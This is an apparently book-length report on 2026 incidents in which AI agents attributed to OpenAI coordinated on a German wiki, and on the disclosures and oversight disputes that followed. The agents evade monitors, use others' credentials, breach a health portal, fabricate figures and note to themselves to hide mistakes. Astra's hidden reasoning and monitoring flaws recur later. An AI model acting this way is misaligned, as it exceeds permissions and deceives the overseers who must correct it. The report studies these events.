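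The agents seem to have been taking a test of web research. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* reports that the questions came in several rounds, with much less time to answer after the first round, and that some agents got questions others had already answered. The agents posted their answers and sources for one another and tried to predict what would come next. They also exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding notice. The agents made backup copies when the moderator deleted pages, and they opened an account with almost the same name as an administrator's.

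Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) instead suggested that OpenAI was probably testing how well the agents could hack. A test of their research skills is more likely, because the questions that have become public are about topics such as wages and cancer statistics. In one respect that makes the incident more worrying, since looking up a wage doesn't require breaking rules, whereas people could blame the Hugging Face breach on a test that had asked agents to attack software.

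Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this. The disagreement is partly about the word "hacking", since neither side denied that the agents had interfered with someone else's site.

### Three totals

News reports gave different numbers of posts. The Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, gave more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE gave roughly 17,000 posts there and roughly 18,000 across all the sites in the report, which also included PublicTestWiki and the parody encyclopedia Uncyclopedia.

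These numbers are compatible. "More than 15,000" is a minimum, perhaps taken from a draft that Reuters saw before publication. The difference between 17,000 and 18,000 is the activity on other sites. Ars Technica and dpa-AFX placed all 18,000 on DseWiki, which is about 1,000 too many. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) rounded the total up to nearly 20,000.

The number of agents is much less certain. The posts carried more than 3,700 names, but an agent could use several, and some agents may have read the wiki without posting.

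### Whose agents they were

The authors were fairly easy to recognize as AI agents. They worked far faster than people can, concentrated on narrow technical questions, and called one another agents. The researchers had to combine several clues, most of them weak on their own, to work out which company was running them.

About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. But anyone can type a company's name into a form, and a prankster might have done so to embarrass OpenAI. A model can also be wrong about its origin. Models from other developers sometimes call themselves ChatGPT because they learned from text that contains so much of ChatGPT's output.

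About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other organisations, including some that run agents. The addresses made it unlikely that the posts came from hobbyists at home, but did not show which customer had rented the machines. A few of the remaining 250 or so edits might have come through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, which some agents had discussed using.

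The type of task pointed to an AI developer. Companies often use timed questions with checkable answers to train and test their models, and few other people would put thousands of agents to work on them. But OpenAI's competitors run similar tests, so the task could narrow the list of suspects but not identify one. TechSpot also mentions requests for the wiki's pages that came from ChatGPT, but these add little evidence because ChatGPT may load a page whenever an ordinary user asks about it.

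The visits by OpenAI staff were much better evidence. On 21 June, visitors using addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. An address does not show who a visitor was or why they came, and an employee might have heard that strangers were using the company's name and gone to look. But these visits began more than ten weeks before the report appeared, on a site almost nobody used, and a hoaxer would have found it very hard to fake an address inside OpenAI's network.

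The agents stopped editing the next day. This could have been a coincidence, since the test might have ended on schedule or the moderator might have found a way to block them. The agents also returned briefly in July, so they had not stopped for good. Still, they used the wiki over 40 days, so an unrelated stop had only about a 1 in 40 chance of falling on the day after the first visit.

The clues were strong together because few other explanations could account for all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that the agents were OpenAI's. The reader judges the names five times as likely if the agents were OpenAI's as if they were not, the Azure addresses three times as likely, and the visits followed by a sudden stop 20 times as likely. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to 75 to one. The clues are not fully independent,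 since a careful hoaxer could have both invented the names and rented computers from Azure. But even without those two clues, the visits and the sudden stop raise the odds to five to one.

TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution when the story appeared. OpenAI confirmed it in a statement on 5 September. The researchers had identified the company correctly without seeing any of its internal records.

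### What the public records could not show

Unlike METR's investigators, the researchers did not have the agents' chains of thought, only what the agents had chosen to tell one another on the wiki. If one agent advised others to hide from human monitors, the researchers could not tell from the post whether it understood that OpenAI would object, or how many others followed the advice.

This makes some of the more dramatic interpretations hard to support. Maurice Chiodo, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reviewed some of the messages and compared them to "the operation of some sort of underground network". The agents did share a hidden meeting place and try to preserve it. But many agents, each trying to finish a timed test, could have left much the same messages without sharing any other purpose.

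The researchers also lacked the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, the rules for scoring them, and any reliable record of which model they were. Von Arx told Reuters that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI had wanted this behaviour. OpenAI later agreed with this sensible inference by calling the incident misalignment, but the instructions would have been better evidence. No one outside the company knew how many agents had taken the same test and never posted, so the posts can't be used to estimate how likely an agent was to join in.

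Willison was puzzled that so many agents had found the same obscure wiki. He suggested that the agents were still in training, and that those using the wiki had done better on the test. Training would then have reinforced the habit, and later agents would have known where to go from the start. If he is right, OpenAI accidentally taught its model to cheat this way, though only the company's training records could confirm it.

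### What insiders told Reuters

Reuters learned things from its sources that the researchers could not get from the wiki. Two people familiar with the matter said that the agents were OpenAI's, that its officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier, and that the company had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators saw the wiki as part of a broader pattern and wanted to look into it more closely, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

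The wiki's logs partly support the first claim. Somebody at OpenAI viewed the wiki on 21 June, nearly eleven weeks before the article. But that person may have reported it only to the team running the test, and the logs do not show when senior officials found out. "Weeks ago" could also mean anything from two weeks to ten.

No public record bears on the second claim, which concerns private discussions. Four people is a respectable number for this kind of allegation, but readers cannot tell whether all four saw the resistance themselves or some heard about it from colleagues.

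OpenAI's spokesperson answered, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison called this denial specific and quite narrow. Reuters had reported that several people, only some of them lawyers, resisted a wider inquiry, whereas OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation of this one incident, so the two statements could both be accurate. In the published comments, the spokesperson also did not deny that officials had known for weeks.

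The allegation grew more serious as other outlets repeated it. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The Reuters article of 4 September describes officials keeping the incident secret and advisers resisting a broader inquiry, but does not mention pressure on employees to keep quiet.

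Willison doubted that there had been a cover-up, because he could not see why OpenAI would try to hide an incident when the evidence was on public websites. But OpenAI could reasonably have expected the incident to stay unnoticed. The posts had been public since May, apparently nobody outside OpenAI had connected them with the company until late August, and the moderator had been deleting them. Still, a company can also fail to publish something because no one is responsible for publishing it, and the evidence available in September fits that explanation and deliberate concealment equally well.

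The spokesperson also complained that OpenAI could not respond meaningfully because Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it read the report before publication. People accused of something should normally have the chance to correct errors beforehand, and the researchers had given the report to one news organisation but not to OpenAI. Yet OpenAI had seen some of the material by 3 September, since it relied on its own analysis of that material when it disputed Olejnik's remark about hacking. It also knew enough to tell Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

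Reuters had an exclusive, but the researchers released their data when the story appeared, so other people could check it that same day. Willison put the data into a searchable database within hours.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" in a post on X on Saturday 5 September, but confirmed little else. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

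OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because agents had broken into another company's systems. It argued that the behaviour on the wiki resembled misalignment it had already described in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. OpenAI conceded that this approach no longer worked well, because misalignment had begun to affect the outside world in new ways. According to Gizmodo, it wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

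The argument has some merit. A company that runs millions of tests cannot announce every odd result, and a good general description may help researchers more than a list of anecdotes. But The Next Web objected that OpenAI was publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances of the same behaviour. DseWiki's moderator could not have learned from a general warning in a system card whose agents were filling the site. OpenAI's distinction between research and security also depends on the harm to OpenAI and other large companies, but the incident was not a research question for the person who spent weeks deleting pages.

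A letter from OpenAI to Congress makes it less clear what the company had already disclosed. Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members wrote to OpenAI on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). OpenAI answered on 31 August, four days before the Reuters article. In his 2 September reply, Casar (2026) quoted a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complained that the company had neither described nor counted them.

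These dates match the wiki incident, but the quoted words do not mention a wiki. Casar cited them while asking how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. The agents on DseWiki already had permission to use the web, though not to post messages there, so the footnote may have referred to other agents, such as those that reached the internet from a hacking test in late May. If OpenAI meant the wiki, its wording was too vague for any member of Congress to work out what had happened.

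Representative Pat Ryan, a Democrat from New York, later said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases and that it had refused to answer. "Refused" is slightly too strong if the footnote was meant as an answer, but they learned about as little from it as they would have from a refusal.

### Volunteers find more sites

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, began sharing more sites within hours of the report. He had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belonged to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

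Confirming the finds took much longer. Most were only a handful of posts, and volunteers could not connect most of the new sites to any company. The Nightingale researchers added ten sites to their own report, while OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives another total. These lists probably overlap, so adding them up would count some sites twice.

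The volunteers' method had two weaknesses. Searching for known phrases would miss agents that wrote differently from those on DseWiki. And once the data was public, anybody could copy the phrases and plant convincing fakes. Posts that a website had dated before 4 September are much safer evidence. For example, agents made close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, long before a hoaxer could have known what to imitate.

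Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found that agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to get figures from an FBI crime statistics site. The agents did not have the owners' permission to use the keys, but the site exists to publish crime figures, and the researchers stressed that the agents had got round limits on automated use without breaking into a private FBI database. DeGraff also found related evidence in Vanderbilt University's public traffic statistics, which showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times.

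All these searches depended on the Nightingale report, so it is reasonable to credit the report with most of what the volunteers found. The volunteers also corrected its account. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the new evidence showed agents trying many places to communicate, both before and after the period the report covered.

### The report to the European Union

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

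Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Nolan writes that Article 55 sets a deadline of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) attributes the deadlines to a code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Constantin's version is more accurate, because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" and the code sets the deadlines in days.

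If the wiki counted as a serious incident and OpenAI became aware of it on 21 June, a 15-day deadline would have passed on 6 July. But the code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and Constantin points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category. OpenAI may have had no duty to report it, in which case its report went beyond what the rules required, even if it arrived late.

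The date of OpenAI's report to the Commission would also indicate whether the Reuters article prompted it. If OpenAI wrote before 4 September, the article cannot have prompted the report, and the company had told a European regulator something it had not clearly told Congress. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether this had happened. If OpenAI wrote on 5 or 6 September, the article very probably prompted the report. The Commission has not disclosed the date, so both remain possible.

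American law put less pressure on OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that no transparency law passed so far in the United States would have covered the wiki incident. He thought OpenAI's promise of a voluntary framework was no substitute for wider laws, since another company might not make the same promise.

### A framework and nineteen cases

By 17 September OpenAI had published its framework for disclosing misalignment, along with a first set of six cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described its previous disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

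Two of the six closely resembled the wiki incident. In one, agents turned an internal software store into a message board, where they exchanged requests for help and acted on each other's notes. In the other, agents that had been told to work only with local files shared them through public websites. In a third case, which resembled the volunteers' findings about access keys, a model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county. It didn't find the figures, so it made them up. In a fourth, a model uploaded its own file so that it could cite it as a source.

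The remaining two cases concerned notes that models had left for themselves. During training, an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote 27 notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and feel no duty to be subservient. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, called these notes relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. Readers would need to know the total number of training runs to judge this for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes encouraging itself to conceal mistakes, and OpenAI said only that there had been "many" of them.

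These reports were more informative than a general statement that agents sometimes deceive people, because they described particular events and in some cases quoted the models' own reasoning. The researchers who read DseWiki had nothing comparable. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it can keep others secret because the framework is voluntary. None of the six was as serious as the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had no worse cases or preferred to start with mild ones.

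By 16 October the total had risen to 19, according to Fortune, and most of the cases dated from May or June. OpenAI may have found some of them only when it searched its old records after the summer's incidents. Its researchers may have known about others for months.

There is a strong case that the wiki report and the Reuters article led OpenAI to adopt the framework. OpenAI promised it one day after they appeared, in the same statement that acknowledged the incident, and published it less than two weeks later. The company had announced no such policy during six weeks of criticism over the Hugging Face breach, though the demands for openness after that breach might eventually have led it to adopt one anyway. The framework led to the later disclosures, although further publicity and questions from Congress also gave OpenAI reasons to keep adding cases.

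Neither the public records nor the insiders would probably have achieved this alone. When Reuters relied mainly on insiders in July, OpenAI's only response was to complain of unspecified inaccuracies. In September anybody could read the agents' posts, so the company had little to gain from a vague denial. But if the posts had been the only evidence, OpenAI could have said it had just learned of them. The staff visits in June and Reuters' two sources made that claim difficult.

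### The Australian health portal and Wikimedia

In late September Australia's prime minister revealed a more serious case. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government was not told until September. CPO Magazine reports that the agent exploited what appeared to be a serious weakness, and that this was believed to be the first time an AI agent had independently breached a national government's system. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. CPO Magazine also describes an extended campaign by agents against the statistics website of the United Nations trade agency, UNCTAD.

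There is little evidence that the wiki story also led to the Australian disclosure, although the two came in the same month. OpenAI had said on 5 September that it was still notifying organisations its models had affected in less significant ways, and it may have begun that work because of the Hugging Face breach. The wiki story probably made further delay more embarrassing, but showing that it did more would require dated correspondence between OpenAI and the Australian government.

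Volunteers could hardly have found the Medicare breach. DseWiki and Vanderbilt's traffic statistics were public, but governments normally keep a health portal's logs private. Australia therefore had to rely on its own security staff or OpenAI to discover the breach, and for about three months neither told the government.

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). The foundation could examine its own servers, and it discovered this activity itself. The Nightingale report, published a month earlier, may well have encouraged the search by showing site owners what such agents looked like. But a sudden influx of millions of automated requests gave the foundation good reason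 to investigate anyway.

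## Dismissed researchers, redacted reviews and official powers, autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigators after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had been looking for the source of a news article about its newest model, and it suspected the three of passing secrets to an outside researcher. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both promising to let evaluators work inside their offices, where the evaluators would need employees willing to talk to them.

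### The Astra leak inquiry

Chains of thought had been some of the best evidence in the Hugging Face investigation. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as writing that the work would have been much harder without them. But they are useful only while models do much of their reasoning in writing. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni had led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, urging developers to preserve this written reasoning. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also signed the paper, which asked developers to report any loss of written reasoning.

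In the summer of 2026 some staff at AI companies were discussing new architectures, or internal designs, that would let a model reason longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Much of what is public about the following weeks comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni told the newspaper that he and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal in August, and that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a copy with Greenblatt, and said that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had first removed the company's secrets.

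On 1 September The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, more capable but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but did not say what it got wrong.

Within days OpenAI released Astra and acknowledged in its system card that the model was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. In one test, OpenAI instructed models to alter their written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that for chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this much control could leave out whatever a monitor was looking for. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

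The system card also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if those alerts relied partly on chains of thought, some of the improvement could have come from reasoning that was no longer visible to the monitors.

OpenAI had tested Astra's control of its reasoning on more than 13,000 tasks, and it probably did not plan and finish that work in the few days after The Information's article. The public would therefore very likely have learned of the problem without it. The article added a probable architectural cause, and OpenAI guards information about architecture more closely than almost anything else.

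Later in September an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

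### The two accounts

OpenAI first said that three unnamed people had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. The next day OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or who received it. It has consistently denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

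The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026).

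Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman then told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

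Nobody has publicly established who gave The Information its story. Greenblatt also denies being the source, and says he never shares confidential information with reporters. These denials prove little, because the real source would probably deny it too. But OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the four of leaking to The Information. Its stated complaint is about the handling of sensitive information, which could be true even if somebody else was the source.

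The deleted messages are also weak evidence. Both someone passing on secrets and a careful researcher would want their messages to disappear, and Korbak called the deletion setting basic security practice in Silicon Valley. He also communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack channels, which the company could read. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. If the deleted messages were innocent, the researchers can no longer use them to show it.

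The researchers' explanation of OpenAI's motive is also unproved. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026). All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development, and OpenAI had tolerated this for some time. Balesni later said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

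In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi acknowledges that an employer may have sound legal reasons for not publishing evidence against former staff. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation, and those legal reasons account for that less well, because OpenAI could have told them privately what they had mishandled without revealing it to competitors.

### Secrets and the people who might talk

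OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. The Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. There was also a safety argument for secrecy. If a technique makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, publishing the details could lead competitors to adopt it. Pachocki worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Someone who shared all of Balesni's fears about such models might still have wanted OpenAI to stop the leak.

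But an inquiry like this also affects people who have leaked nothing. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and no one has surveyed OpenAI's staff to check, but the fear would be reasonable. Because the company has not said what the three did wrong, employees can't tell which conversations with evaluators would be safe. California's whistleblower law offers little help, since it does not protect disclosures to evaluators or reporters.

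OpenAI had already dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. This would take the company little effort. It could name the approved messaging system, list the subjects that need permission and keep a record of each exchange. These steps would protect its secrets better than inspecting phones after a leak. Clear rules would not help reporters, whose sources generally break some rule by speaking. The main effect of the inquiry on reporters is that their sources at OpenAI must now expect the company to ask for their personal phones.

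Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, which they asked OpenAI to answer by 13 November. No reply appears to have been made public by early December. OpenAI may have answered privately, and individual members of Congress cannot compel it to answer.

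The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to continue a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. In November OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of those models from 20 September to 1 October. If this was the same pause, it had ended four weeks before the lawmakers made their request.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR far more access that autumn, though readers saw only part of METR's findings. METR's first review, published on 20 October, concerned Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very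 unlikely to have escaped detection, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method, but METR says the review's conclusions did not change.

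METR's best guess was that the risk in July had been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The two organisations agreed that the risk was low but disagreed on much of the argument for it. The disagreement matters because capabilities are growing, and if the models are safe mainly because they are weak, each stronger model needs a new argument.

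The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving them out made the company look better, whether or not it intended that.

METR had much deeper access in its other investigation. From 12 August to 29 October it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using data on training and computing, test results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

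METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, a company that had doubled its pace would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

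Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, was a more useful measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that outsiders looking only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

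Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress, so readers could not tell which ones METR had considered. METR reported seeing no major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the work.

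Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply to much the same facts, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much for profit.

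The result also needs careful reading because it is partly good news for Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and many investors would be pleased to learn that its progress had doubled. METR's criticism of the company's earlier reporting is harder to explain as advertising. METR found that the public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

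In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the report, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

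On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had started its own analysis before METR published, so METR's publication may have affected the timing or wording more than the decision.

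Earlier reviews had also changed what Anthropic wrote. METR (2026) released two versions of its review of the February risk report. The second covered changes that Anthropic was expected to make in response, and METR explained the differences between the versions in an appendix.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might well have kept telling the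 public that there were three incidents.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are much better terms than METR had for its October review.

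CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's access as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, so its terms are a poor guide to how Anthropic treats outsiders in general.

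Even METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Architecture is at the centre of the Astra dispute, and an evaluator who doesn't know a model's architecture may find it hard to judge how much of its reasoning happens out of sight. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason.

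Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He argued that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, while six people can examine only a small part of what a laboratory does. The number of transcripts supports his argument, since six people who each read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 670 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic scanned. They will have to rely on samples and AI tools, and METR's investigators had already found such tools unreliable at OpenAI.

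On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The researchers later feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks.

OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at the company to examine its monitoring system. This exercise was separate from the Hugging Face investigation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to escape security limits and act with all of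 a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but the public got only a broad summary, in October. The evaluators had agreed to this and could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. The pilot therefore probably made OpenAI's systems safer without giving outsiders much basis for judging them.

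On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. This fulfilled its promise to hire outside assessors and its October promise to announce contracts soon, but not Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The agreements give assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of the September pledge. OpenAI called this a first phase and could still extend the agreements.

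For Apollo's part of this limited assessment, six people will spend four months testing four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company. The claims are that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is close to what Korbak and Balesni had been arguing about. Apollo will have access to selected models, training data and flagged behaviour. OpenAI helps make that selection, so a good result on the third claim will be convincing only if Apollo can explain how it knows the records are complete.

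METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had reportedly named as the suspected leaker. This gives METR another reason to be interested in how OpenAI's staff may talk to assessors.

### What each outsider can demand, see and publish

Reporters and evaluators depend on voluntary help. Some public authorities can compel a company to answer, but those with the strongest powers tend to publish the least.

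| | What they can demand | What they usually see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Nothing | Documents and accounts from sources, and public traces | Anything lawful, without the company's approval |
| METR's team at Anthropic | What the company has agreed to provide | Internal tools, records and staff, but not model architecture | Its findings, minus narrow categories of information |
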